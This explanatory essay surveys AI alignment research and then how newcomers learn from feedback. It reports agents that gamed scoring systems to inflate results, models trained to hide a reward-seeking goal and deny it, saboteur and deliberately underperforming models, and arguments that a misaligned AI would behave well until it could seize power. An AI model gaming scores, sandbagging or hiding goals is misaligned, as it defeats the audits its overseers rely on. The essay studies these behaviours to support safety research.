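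Developers have already caught and partly fixed some failures in this way. Unfinished versions of Claude 3.7 cheated on programming tasks in tests, and Anthropic reduced the cheating by adjusting the training. After the July 2026 incident, the UK institute stopped connecting models to the internet by default in its hacking tests. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed part of their training to improve safety after a series of misalignment incidents. In each case people noticed the failure and survived it, although some of those affected in July had never agreed to take part in a test.

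The bumpers essay acknowledges a weakness in its method. Each time developers reject a model and train another, they risk selecting one that is misaligned but happens to pass the audits. The risk depends on how often training produces an aligned model. Suppose the audits catch 99% of misaligned models and never reject an aligned one. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, developers will need about two attempts to get a pass, and the passing model will have about a 1% chance of being misaligned. If only one attempt in 1,000 produces an aligned model, they will need about 91 attempts, and the passing model will have about a 91% chance of being misaligned.

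The same effect made most of a radar operator's reports wrong when targets were rare. This reasoning treats each attempt as independent, whereas the essay recommends that developers learn from each failure to improve the odds. Even so, a developer whose model finally passes after dozens of rejections should trust it much less than if it had passed on the second try. The essay estimates that excellent and varied audits might remain reliable for thousands of rounds, while a developer with two or three audits and bad luck could be misled after a handful.

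### The case that cannot be rehearsed

The pessimists agree that trial and error works when people can see their mistakes and survive them. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that the remaining danger therefore lies in cases where trial and error fails. It might fail because a system's abilities grow too suddenly, or because its faults are hidden from the people testing it.

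Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), distinguish the period before an AI system is able to overpower humanity from the period after. Developers can study and correct the system only in the first period, but their methods have to work in the second, under conditions where nobody has been able to try them. Engineers who build space probes face a milder version of this problem, because they can test every part on the ground but cannot reach the probe to repair it after launch.

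On this view, a long record of good behaviour is weak evidence about the case that matters most, when people can no longer shut the system down. A misaligned system that understood its position would have a reason to behave well until then, so it would pass the same tests as an aligned one. Developers might tell the two apart by staging a fake opportunity to seize power, but only if the system believed the opportunity was real. They might fool today's models but not a much more capable one.

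Working from theory instead of experiments does not remove the difficulty. A theorist can prove things about an idealised superintelligence, but has to judge whether the assumptions would hold for a real one, because none exists to check them against.

### Whether lessons from weaker models carry over

The optimists concede much of this. Leike told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models are not really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, expects many methods to start failing once models are far beyond human ability. Anthropic limits the bumpers proposal to early systems of about human level, and accepts that much more capable systems might get past the audits in ways no human tester would think of.

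The two sides disagree about whether developers can get from current AI systems to much more capable ones in steps small enough for the lessons of one model to hold for the next. Garriga-Alonso thinks they can, because progress has been smooth. Anthropic hopes that well-aligned systems of about human ability will do much of the research needed to align their successors. Yudkowsky expects at least one step to be too large, and Bowkis and colleagues think that handing the research over to AI systems could go wrong without anyone noticing.

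Smooth past progress supports the optimists only up to a point, because a model's general ability can rise steadily while a particular behaviour changes abruptly. Four days before the release of Fable 5.2, peralice published a post saying that models often kept cheating even when it was obvious that they were being tested. A line about a benchmark had barely changed Fable 5.1's cheating rate, but it sharply cut Fable 5.2's. This is one small experiment, but it shows how a lesson about evaluation awareness could go out of date in a single version.

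Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models have also become better aligned on several measures, though not fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes. Developers have seen little sign of serious scheming, so they can use some models to monitor others. But if models did begin to scheme, according to the essay, even measuring their alignment would be hard. The encouraging measurements therefore depend partly on the absence of scheming, the problem that most worries pessimists.

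Developers could test the gradual view with each new model. Before training it, they could write down how they expect it to behave based on its predecessors, then compare the prediction with what they find. A series of accurate predictions would be a reason to trust the next one, unless the next model was a much larger step than those before it. A wrong prediction would also be useful if the model was still too weak to do much damage.

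## Alignment problems that have been given a score

A developer who predicts how the next model will behave cannot check the prediction until that model exists. Some alignment researchers can check their results much sooner because they design problems with known answers. They hide the answers from whoever is working on the problem and use them to score each attempt. In two studies published in 2026, AI agents working on such problems beat human researchers' results within days.

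### A weak teacher and a strong student

If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them on tasks where human judgement is unreliable. Researchers can study a small version of this problem by using a weak AI model in place of the people. The weak model labels examples, getting some of them wrong, and a stronger model learns from the labels. The strong model's results can range from repeating the weak model's mistakes to doing as well as if every label had been right.

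Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measure success as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

The ceiling is the accuracy the same strong model reaches after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, there are 20 points to recover. A student that reaches 64.6% has recovered 4.6 of them, a PGR of 0.23, and one that reaches 79.4% has recovered 19.4, a PGR of 0.97. A student as accurate as its teacher scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0.

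Researchers can calculate the ceiling only because they already have the correct labels. They won't have those labels for a task that no human can judge, which is the situation the experiment is meant to represent. In this respect, measuring PGR is like testing radar on an aircraft flying a known course.

### Nine agents and five days

Anthropic published the study in April 2026. For each pair of chatbot replies, the models had to predict which one people had preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR was 0.23.

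The researchers then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent could propose a method, write the code, train the student and send its predictions to a server that returned a PGR. A training run took less than two hours. The agents posted their findings to a shared forum and could borrow one another's code. After five days and 800 agent-hours, they reached a PGR of 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

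Most of the agents' ideas were simple enough for the researchers to follow. One method, with a PGR of 0.78, began by recording which replies the strong model preferred before any training. It compared those preferences with the teacher's labels to estimate when the teacher was likely to be wrong, and adjusted the labels accordingly. It then trained the student on the adjusted labels and repeated the process. Wen and colleagues report that the agents also succeeded with many approaches that the researchers had expected to fail.

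Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that agents made much more progress when each began with a different vague suggestion, such as using tools that read a model's internal activity. Without these suggestions, agents quickly settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score. Detailed instructions about how to work made the agents do worse.

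The comparison with the two researchers is loose. If they worked eight-hour days, they put in about 112 hours between them, a seventh of what the agents had. They were tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited answers, which let them adapt their methods to the test.

Some of the agents raised the score without solving the problem, by exploiting accidental patterns in the data and weaknesses in the scoring system. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the system, the agents found new ones. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries. A second test on data from a different source would normally expose a shortcut, but on mathematics and coding tasks some shortcuts passed that test too.

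### Whether the ideas worked elsewhere

A method that had merely adapted to the chat data should fail on a different task, so Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' best methods to judging mathematical answers and computer code. They allowed themselves to adjust settings but not to change the methods.

The best idea carried over to both mathematics and code, with PGRs of 0.94 and 0.47. The code score was still about double the best human-tuned result. The other idea scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code than for mathematics.

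The researchers also tried one of the top ideas, the label-adjusting method, on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that train Anthropic's commercial models. This was the trial closest to real use, and the result improved by half a point, which was within the noise. On the 20-point gap in the earlier example, half a point would be a PGR of 0.025. Wen and colleagues tested only one idea this way, and they suspect that they drew out the larger model's opinions too crudely.

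Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation because it had a single objective measure of success. The study shows how quickly agents can improve such a score, but it is weaker evidence that the methods would help people supervise a model more capable than they are.

### Ten failures with public benchmarks

A second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), gave agents problems closer to those developers deal with every day. The study covered ten kinds of bad behaviour that other researchers had already built tests for, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, seeking power, cheating on tasks, and giving in to "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training).

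Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They began with a survey of earlier research, which other agents had compiled. Each then proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, and received a score. The score for one benchmark has the same form as PGR, with a perfect result as the ceiling:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score).

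If a model gave honest answers 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, the method closed half the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the scores, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closed 0.8 of the gap on two benchmarks and 0.1 on the third would get 0.4, compared with 0.57 for an ordinary average. A method got zero if there was any benchmark it didn't improve. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

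The researchers kept one further benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. The agents' top method did better than no treatment on all ten of these benchmarks. The gains also held when the researchers applied methods to larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the originals. When an automated auditor held conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the treated models did better on almost every failure.

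The variety of benchmarks mattered because the improvement did not generalise when Chen and colleagues had agents work on only one. The agents could raise whichever score they were given, so the people who chose the tests had a large influence on whether the result was useful.

The study also included 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented and scored. The 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On three, no human idea both improved every benchmark and passed the check for damage.

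Chen and colleagues advise against reading this as a direct contest, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the best of many noisy measurements is usually too high. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error of about two points, the top score would average about five points above its true value. The hidden benchmarks are better evidence that the methods worked, since the agents never saw them.

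The human researchers had expertise but only one attempt, with no feedback, and many of their ideas failed, while the agents had about 150 scored attempts. This unfairness makes the result more relevant to how people learn. In another 30 runs, Chen and colleagues gave the agents a human researcher's idea to start from, and those agents did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Nobody let the researchers see their scores and try again, which would have separated the effect of ability from that of feedback.

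The agents were not beginners in the way a physicist new to alignment would be, since they had learned from an enormous amount of text. They also relied on other people's work, but Turing too started with good feedback and with what the Poles had already found out. In a trial on flattery, removing the survey of earlier research cut the share of the gap the agents closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. Stopping them from reading one another's results cut it from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

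The researchers detected less cheating than in the April study. They used an AI monitor to examine the records of all 1,601 runs and excluded 39 (2.4%). In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and none was the method the study reports. Chen and colleagues add that their agents did not try very hard to avoid detection, and that an agent that tried harder could do more damage.

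In a further experiment, they asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent raised the early version's score on the automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. It used about 2,400 training examples, very few for this kind of work. The audit covered only the ten failures the agent was trying to fix, so the two versions could differ a great deal in other ways.

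### Planting a flaw and looking for it

These studies asked agents to fix a known fault. An auditor has the harder task of finding out whether a model has a fault at all, and for a real model nobody knows the answer. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) gives this as a reason for creating faults on purpose. A model with a deliberate fault is called a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

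In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and a second team tries to find it without being told what it is. The first team knows what it planted, so it can count what the second team misses, just as Mackworth could count the signals that people missed in his clock test.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an influential game of this kind in March 2025. They used a common training method in which a program called a reward model scores an AI model's answers, and the AI model learns to produce answers that score high. Reward models have biases, so an AI model can learn to give answers that score well but don't serve the user. The team wanted a model that pursued high scores in this way as a general goal and kept that goal secret.

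*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the original team trained the model. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate or answers that end with film recommendations. They then trained it to exploit all but a few of these biases. In the replication, the model also exploited the omitted biases, which suggests that it had learned the general goal and not just a list of habits. In the last stage, the trainers taught it to deny having the goal.

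Four human teams investigated the original model, and three found the hidden goal. This was encouraging, but one model and four teams provide very little data. The teams also could not repeat the exercise, because they now knew the answer.

Anthropic's remedy was to use AI agents as players, since each new copy starts without knowing the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, reports that a single agent won the same game 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their early guesses. When the researchers ran many agents at once and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

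### A benchmark for auditors

The most substantial successor in 2026 is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. The four models for each behaviour differ in how the behaviour was planted and how the model was trained not to confess. One behaviour is subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another is giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic while treating everyone else normally.

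An AI agent investigates each model, then makes ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any guess is right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation, and 58.0% of the time with the best extra tool.

Some tools helped a lot in particular cases. The agent rarely discovered the favouritism towards Anthropic by talking to the model. When one tool made the model write what a user might say next, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up that clue and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the team had planted it.

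At other times the agent had the evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. A tool that reads the model's internal activity found features related to programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a guess against the evidence is easy for an auditor, but coming up with the right guess is much harder. Bletchley had the same difficulty during the U-boat blackout of 1942.

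The success rate also depended heavily on how the team had trained the models. It averaged 51.3% across tools for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the milder training against confessing. For models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, the average was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. A researcher with only the easier models would have thought several of the tools were useful.

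Other researchers soon tried to raise scores on AuditBench. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used hundreds of models with known planted behaviours to train an add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. An agent with this add-on succeeded 59% of the time on AuditBench, against 53% for the next best method in the paper's comparison. The real lead may be smaller, because Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for their own best tool. In November 2026, *WaXup* used AuditBench models to test a further improvement on the same idea.

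The add-on did less well on the replica of Marks's model. With it, the model's answers disclosed 16 of the 52 biases, compared with two without it. But the answers never disclosed the goal behind all 52, which was to score well with reward models. An auditor who found and fixed those 16 biases could leave that goal in place.

### False alarms

AuditBench measures misses but not false alarms, because every one of its models has a planted flaw and the agent always makes ten guesses. An auditor that reported a flaw in every model could therefore score well. Anyone who uses an audit to decide whether to release a model also needs to know how often it wrongly flags a harmless one.

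*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which an AI auditor read conversations with an ordinary model that had no planted flaw. The auditor reported a hidden flaw 92% of the time when the model's instructions forbade it to deny having a goal, and about half the time with two other sets of instructions. The supposed flaw was usually something vague that applies to most chatbots, such as a goal of keeping users engaged.

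An auditor that detects 58% of flawed models and raises a false alarm on half of the sound ones would pass 42% of flawed models and 50% of sound ones. A pass would therefore multiply the odds that a model is sound by 0.50 ÷ 0.42, or about 1.2, which is less than one deciban. This is a rough illustration, since the two rates come from different experiments and no actual auditor has exactly this record. But with that many false alarms, a 58% detection rate would be much less useful than it sounds.

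Two games with human auditors did include harmless models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026) tested a light version of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. One researcher, helped by an automated auditor, sorted all five correctly in two hours, a result that tossing a coin for each model would produce one time in 32.

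The automated auditor flagged only one of the three saboteurs in its own summary. It had collected clear evidence against the others, including statements that they intended sabotage, but lost that evidence when it averaged over about 2,100 conversations. The human found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. None of the saboteurs had learned to hide their sabotage, so the game tested only the easiest version of the task.

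The auditors did much worse when the other team tried to fool them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK's AI Security Institute in which two of five models deliberately underperformed on tests, while the three harmless ones had odd habits meant to distract the auditors. After 160 hours, the auditors had classified one model correctly. They had missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, they classified two correctly, slightly worse than chance.

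Five models are too few to give a reliable success rate for either game. But the contrast shows how much an audit's result depends on whether the model or its makers are trying to hide something.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

A high score in an auditing game is useful only if the same methods would also find the flaws that models pick up by accident. Researchers have reasons to think planted flaws could be either easier or harder to find than natural ones.

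Planted flaws might be easier to find than flaws that develop gradually over months of ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each model briefly on one narrow behaviour, and earlier research had found that such training changes a small and recognisable part of a model's internal activity. The effects of a gradual flaw might be more spread out. But planted flaws might also be harder to find, because the trainers set out to hide them. Taylor and colleagues note that a model trained directly to underperform need not reason about it in writing, so an auditor who reads its reasoning may find nothing, whereas a model that decided for itself to underperform might reveal this in its reasoning.

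Planting a flaw can also damage the model in ways that affect the audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, studied models with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. Their makers had trained them to answer only yes or no. The models followed the rule but had become worse at ordinary conversation, and some gave no explanation when asked for one. When Wang and colleagues used a different training method to plant the same rules in 80 fresh copies, the copies behaved much more like normal models.

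Repairing the models changed what auditors could find. One tool, which translates a model's internal activity into likely next words, tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In a second collection of 19 models, the tool worked better the more closely a model resembled the original. A researcher testing it on badly damaged models might have rejected it for poor results that were due to the damage.

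Wang and colleagues checked eleven earlier projects that had created model organisms. All eleven had measured whether the planted behaviour appeared, but none had fully measured whether the model could still hold an ordinary conversation. That is fairly easy to fix, since researchers can compare a model organism with the model it came from. Comparing a planted flaw with a natural one is harder, because researchers have to find a natural one first.

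The answer key can also be incomplete. The AuditBench models started as ordinary models with quirks of their own. If an agent reports a real problem that nobody planted, the benchmark marks the report as wrong.

There is some evidence that the methods work on natural flaws. One of the agents that Anthropic built in 2025 found seven of ten planted behaviours, and when the company then used it on Claude 4, it found several unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted. The share of natural flaws it finds is unknown, because nobody knows how many there are in total.

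### Choosing what to score

Because their attempts were scored, the agents in these studies had most of the advantages of the wartime codebreakers. The agents could tell quickly and with little effort whether an attempt had worked, everyone could agree on the result, and a failed attempt did no harm. They made rapid progress on problems that were new to them, without much guidance from experienced researchers. This supports the idea that good feedback can make up for a lack of experience, at least for newcomers who can run hundreds of experiments.

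The Bletchley codebreakers also didn't have to decide what to measure, because a readable message was itself the goal. A PGR of 0.97 on chat data is only a proxy. Its value depends on whether small models resemble large ones and whether a weak AI teacher makes the same sort of mistakes as a human, neither of which can be determined from the PGR. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

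Some important failures will be difficult to score. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have no score to improve if a failure is so new or rare that no benchmark exists. Other failures may appear only after an agent has been working for days. Half-hour training runs let the agents try hundreds of ideas, but a week-long test would allow very few. Chen and colleagues expect that research on model capabilities might then get ahead of alignment research, because it gets feedback more easily.

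One proposal is to train a model to predict which failures will appear in the next generation of models, scoring its predictions against the record of earlier generations. This would make part of a fuzzy task checkable. The predictions would be least reliable for kinds of failure that no earlier model had shown.

Anthropic's more ambitious hope is that, if agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many subjects, developers could use it to train other agents to judge work on fuzzy research tasks, such as planning a project. Those agents could then score work that has no score today. But someone would first have to check whether they judged project plans well, without a hidden set of correct answers to compare their judgements with.

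## How newcomers learn when feedback is fast, late or missing

The AI agents in these studies received a score after every attempt. Newcomers to alignment research can sometimes arrange similar feedback, but on the field's central question they have to rely on their own and their colleagues' judgement. Psychologists have studied for decades when practice improves judgement and when it only makes people more confident.

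### Two conditions for trusting a hunch

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how often experts' intuition fails, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose intuition was very good. They worked together for several years, expecting to disagree, but found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set two conditions for trusting an experienced person's hunch. The situation must contain reliable clues to what will happen, and the person must have had long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

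Fire commanders usually meet both conditions, because a building about to collapse gives some warning and the commander soon finds out whether it fell. Nurses in a newborn intensive care unit could likewise tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers took them through particular cases and drew out a list of signs. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers then used the list to train new nurses.

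Stock-pickers don't meet the first condition. If public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price. Long-range political forecasters don't meet it either. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed experts' forecasts for years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. The clues don't have to be certain, though, since a good poker player loses many hands and still learns which bets are worth making.

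The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment kind if it gives people accurate and prompt feedback, and wicked if feedback is missing or misleading. Hogarth (2002) warns in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* that people in wicked environments can become confident in responses that are quite inaccurate. Kahneman and Klein repeat Hogarth's example of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease and each new case seemed to confirm his hunch.

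The British bomber crews of 1941 also worked in a wicked environment, because their bombs exploded whether or not they had found the right town. Something similar could happen to a newcomer to alignment research who trains a model to stop cheating and sees the cheating disappear from the tests. If the model has only learned to recognise the tests, the newcomer could trust a method that hides the problem.

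Accurate feedback doesn't always reduce people's confidence. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

It also takes many results to find out whether a researcher's hunches are any good. Suppose the researcher's guesses about which experiments will work are either right 70% of the time or no better than a coin toss, and both seem equally likely at first. In Turing's units, a correct guess adds 10 × log₁₀(0.7 ÷ 0.5), or about 1.5 decibans, of evidence for real skill, and a wrong guess subtracts about 2.2. If the researcher really is right 70% of the time, the average gain is about 0.36 decibans per guess, so reaching odds of 20 to 1, or 13 decibans, takes about 36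 guesses.

A weather forecaster who makes one forecast a day gets 36 answers in just over five weeks. A researcher who needs a three-month project to settle each guess would wait nine years for that many, and AI models would have changed a great deal by then.

### Drawing a line blindfolded

Psychologists call information about how an attempt turned out "knowledge of results". In a 1932 experiment, Trowbridge and Cason had 60 adults practise a task 100 times. Hanover College's *Motor Learning and Knowledge of Results* describes the task as drawing a three-inch line while blindfolded. One group heard nothing about their attempts, and a second heard nonsense. A third learned only whether each line was right or wrong. A fourth learned whether it was too long or too short, and by how many eighths of an inch. *Knowledge of Results Precision and Learning* (Mendes and Godinho, 1994) reports that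 the fourth group did best.

A participant told that a line is "five-eighths too long" knows what to change, but one told only that it is "wrong" has to guess whether to draw the next line longer or shorter. If all the errors are within an inch either way, a report in eighths of an inch has 17 possible values and can carry up to about four bits of information, compared with at most one bit for right or wrong. The wrong letters in a nearly readable Enigma message similarly helped codebreakers see what to change. An alignment researcher who learns only that a reviewer was unconvinced gets much less guidance.

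Trowbridge and Cason measured performance only while people were still receiving feedback. Mendes and Godinho looked at 31 studies of how precise feedback should be, and the results for adults are weaker in later tests.

| When experimenters measured performance | Experiments | More precise feedback helped | No effect | Other result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During practice | 26 | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| In a later test of the same skill | 12 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
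| On a different task | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

In some experiments, people who got less feedback did worse in training but remembered the skill better afterwards. One explanation is that learners who are told about every error never have to notice errors for themselves. Most of these experiments used simple movements such as turning a knob, so they are weak evidence about how people learn to do research. Still, they give some reason to worry that someone trained only on scored problems will struggle when there is no score.

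### Feedback that makes people worse

*The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, a 1996 meta-analysis by Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi, is the largest collection of evidence on feedback, with 607 comparisons and 23,663 observations. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, which would put a typical person who received it ahead of about 66% of those who didn't. But in more than a third of the comparisons, people who received feedback did worse.

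Chance could not explain the bad results of feedback, and criticism was no more likely than praise to cause them. Kluger and DeNisi, in *Feedback Interventions* (1998), suggest that the result depends on where feedback directs a person's attention. Feedback about the task can help people correct what they are doing. Feedback that makes them think about themselves uses up attention and stirs up feelings that interfere with the work. Praise and destructive criticism can both do this, and both helped less than comments about the task.

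Feedback also helped less when the task was complex or unfamiliar, which is probably when people needed it most. It helped more when people had set clear goals beforehand. Kluger and DeNisi admit they have no good theory of which tasks benefit from feedback, and their explanation concerns motivation more than learning. But a newcomer to alignment has a complex and unfamiliar task, and much of the feedback is the opinion of a senior researcher who may later decide whether to hire them. It would probably help if the two agreed in advance what a project was meant to find out and discussed only that.

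### Weather forecasters and doctors

*Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) reports that people who say they are 90% sure of a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time. American weather forecasters did much better. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) examined official and experimental forecasts and found that when forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time.

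Weather forecasters make the same kind of prediction every day, write down a probability, and find out within 24 hours whether it rained. Doctors often wait much longer and may never get a clear answer. A patient may recover because of the treatment, in spite of it, or because the first diagnosis was wrong. Patients who come back are also not typical, so a doctor who learns mostly from them can misjudge how well the first treatment works.

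An Overcoming Bias blog post, *Overconfidence Erases Doc Advantage*, cites a finding that when doctors were on average 88% confident that a patient had pneumonia, only 20% of those patients had it. Doctors can be wrong about the overall probability and still be good at judging which patients are more likely to have the disease. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009, a reprint of work from 1981) found that doctors at an outpatient clinic overestimated the chance of pneumonia but gave sensible weight to the presence or absence of different symptoms.

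This is like the difference between threshold and sensitivity on a radar screen. The doctors could detect relevant differences but set their estimates too high, perhaps because missing pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. Prompt numerical feedback could correct the estimates fairly easily, but it would be harder to help a doctor who didn't know which symptoms mattered.

A single profession can contain both kinds of learning environment. Kahneman and Klein use the term fractionated expertise for being expert in some parts of a job and not in others. Weather forecasters are better at predicting rain than hail. Auditors who are good at checking hard data, such as the money customers owe, may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. An earlier review by the psychologist James Shanteau listed photo interpreters among the professionals with real expertise and intelligence analysts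 among those who performed poorly. Kahneman and Klein think even professionals find it hard to see where their own expertise ends.

### Three recruits at Bletchley Park

Mavis Lever was 19 and had been studying German at University College London when she joined Dillwyn Knox's section at Bletchley in 1940. Knox was attacking the Italian Navy's version of Enigma, which had no plug-board, and expected many messages to begin with PERX, the Italian word "per" ("for") followed by an X in place of a space. One evening in September, Lever got PER followed by an S. She guessed the word was PERSONALE ("personal") and worked through the night until she had broken the message. In March 1941 she helped decode the signals that warned the British fleet before the Battle of Cape Matapan.

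On another occasion Lever noticed that a long Italian message did not contain the letter L. Enigma never enciphered a letter to itself, so she guessed that an operator told to send a dummy message had pressed L again and again. That gave her a crib as long as the message, from which the section could work out the wiring of a new wheel.

Rolf Noskwith, a German-born mathematics student from Cambridge, joined Hut 8 on 19 June 1941. Within months he proposed a crib for an officer-only naval signal, and a search confirmed it. Peter Hilton arrived on 12 January 1942, aged 18, with about a year of mathematics at Oxford and self-taught German. He began in Hut 8 and moved to the Tunny teleprinter cipher late that year. Colleagues there admired his ability to combine two streams of teleprinter letters in his head, which made him very good at separating messages that a German operator had sent on the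 same key. Hilton's first significant contribution is harder to date, because much of this work was a steady supply of solved messages.

These recruits became useful long before they could have become masters by ordinary standards. Larrick and Feiler say that top experts in fields such as chess and music have typically practised for about 10,000 hours, although some chess grandmasters have needed only 3,000. A recruit working 48 hours a week at Bletchley had worked about 800 hours after four months.

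### What else made them quick

Feedback was only one reason for their speed. The agency had chosen people who already had some of the necessary skills. Lever and Hilton knew German, and Noskwith had grown up with it. All three joined small sections with experienced colleagues to learn from, such as Knox and Turing. They also had narrow jobs. Noskwith, for example, had to find a phrase that a German officer might have used, while others designed the machine that would test it.

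They also inherited methods. Larrick and Feiler point out that medical students don't have to discover treatments by experimenting on patients, because their teachers pass on the findings of thousands of earlier studies. The students then practise on real cases with a senior doctor watching. Bletchley's newcomers likewise started with what the Poles, Knox and Turing had already worked out. The three newcomers described here are well known because they succeeded, and people who spent the war unable to find a crib were less likely to write memoirs, so the three probably learned faster than average.

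Wartime bomber crews help separate the effect of feedback from the other causes of newcomers' success. They had passed selection, trained under instructors, learned an established method of navigation, and practised one task on raid after raid, but many kept missing their targets by miles while they had no reliable feedback. Their accuracy improved later, when photographs provided that feedback, although new navigation equipment also helped.

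The talented people in Bletchley's Research Section spent about three months on the Tunny machine without making progress, because they learned so little from their failures. But William Tutte, who then solved the problem, was a recent arrival, so newcomers can sometimes contribute even where feedback is poor.

Chen and colleagues' study of AI agents provides some more direct evidence. The agents did worse without the survey of earlier research or one another's findings, but still made progress as long as they received scores.

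Feedback seems to matter most for improving at a job, while the other advantages determine how much a newcomer has to learn. Organisations that want to train alignment researchers can supply most of those other advantages by choosing people carefully, giving them a mentor and a narrow project, and teaching them the existing methods.

### How alignment newcomers learn now

MATS, a programme that began in late 2021, works much like this. It pairs newcomers with established researchers for a main phase that lasted ten weeks in 2025 and twelve in 2026, and many participants then continue for six months or more. MATS says about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety. Anthropic started a similar Fellows programme in 2025, which pays people to do safety research full-time under mentors, mostly from the company. Anthropic reported that over 80% of the first group produced papers and over 40% later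 joined the company. It planned four months of work for the 2026 groups.

These are impressive results for a few months of work, and they count against the idea that outsiders need many years before they can do anything useful in alignment. But the programmes choose people who might have done well anyway, and many participants already know machine learning. Measuring what the training adds would require comparing participants with similar applicants who narrowly missed a place. A job in the field shows that an employer valued the person's work, but the employer may have been wrong.

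The papers are better evidence of skill, though mainly of skill at running experiments. In 2025 two Anthropic fellows, Alex Cloud and Minh Le, led a study of what their team called subliminal learning. They gave a model a preference for owls, used it to generate lists of numbers, and trained a second copy of the original model on the numbers alone. The second copy developed the same preference. The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different original models.

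This result was important and surprising, and the team could check every step. They could count how often the second model named the owl as its favourite animal, and compare that with the count for a model trained on ordinary numbers. It is much harder to judge how often more dangerous tendencies would spread this way during commercial training, or how much a developer should worry about them. A newcomer can write an excellent paper without finding out whether their judgement on such questions is good.

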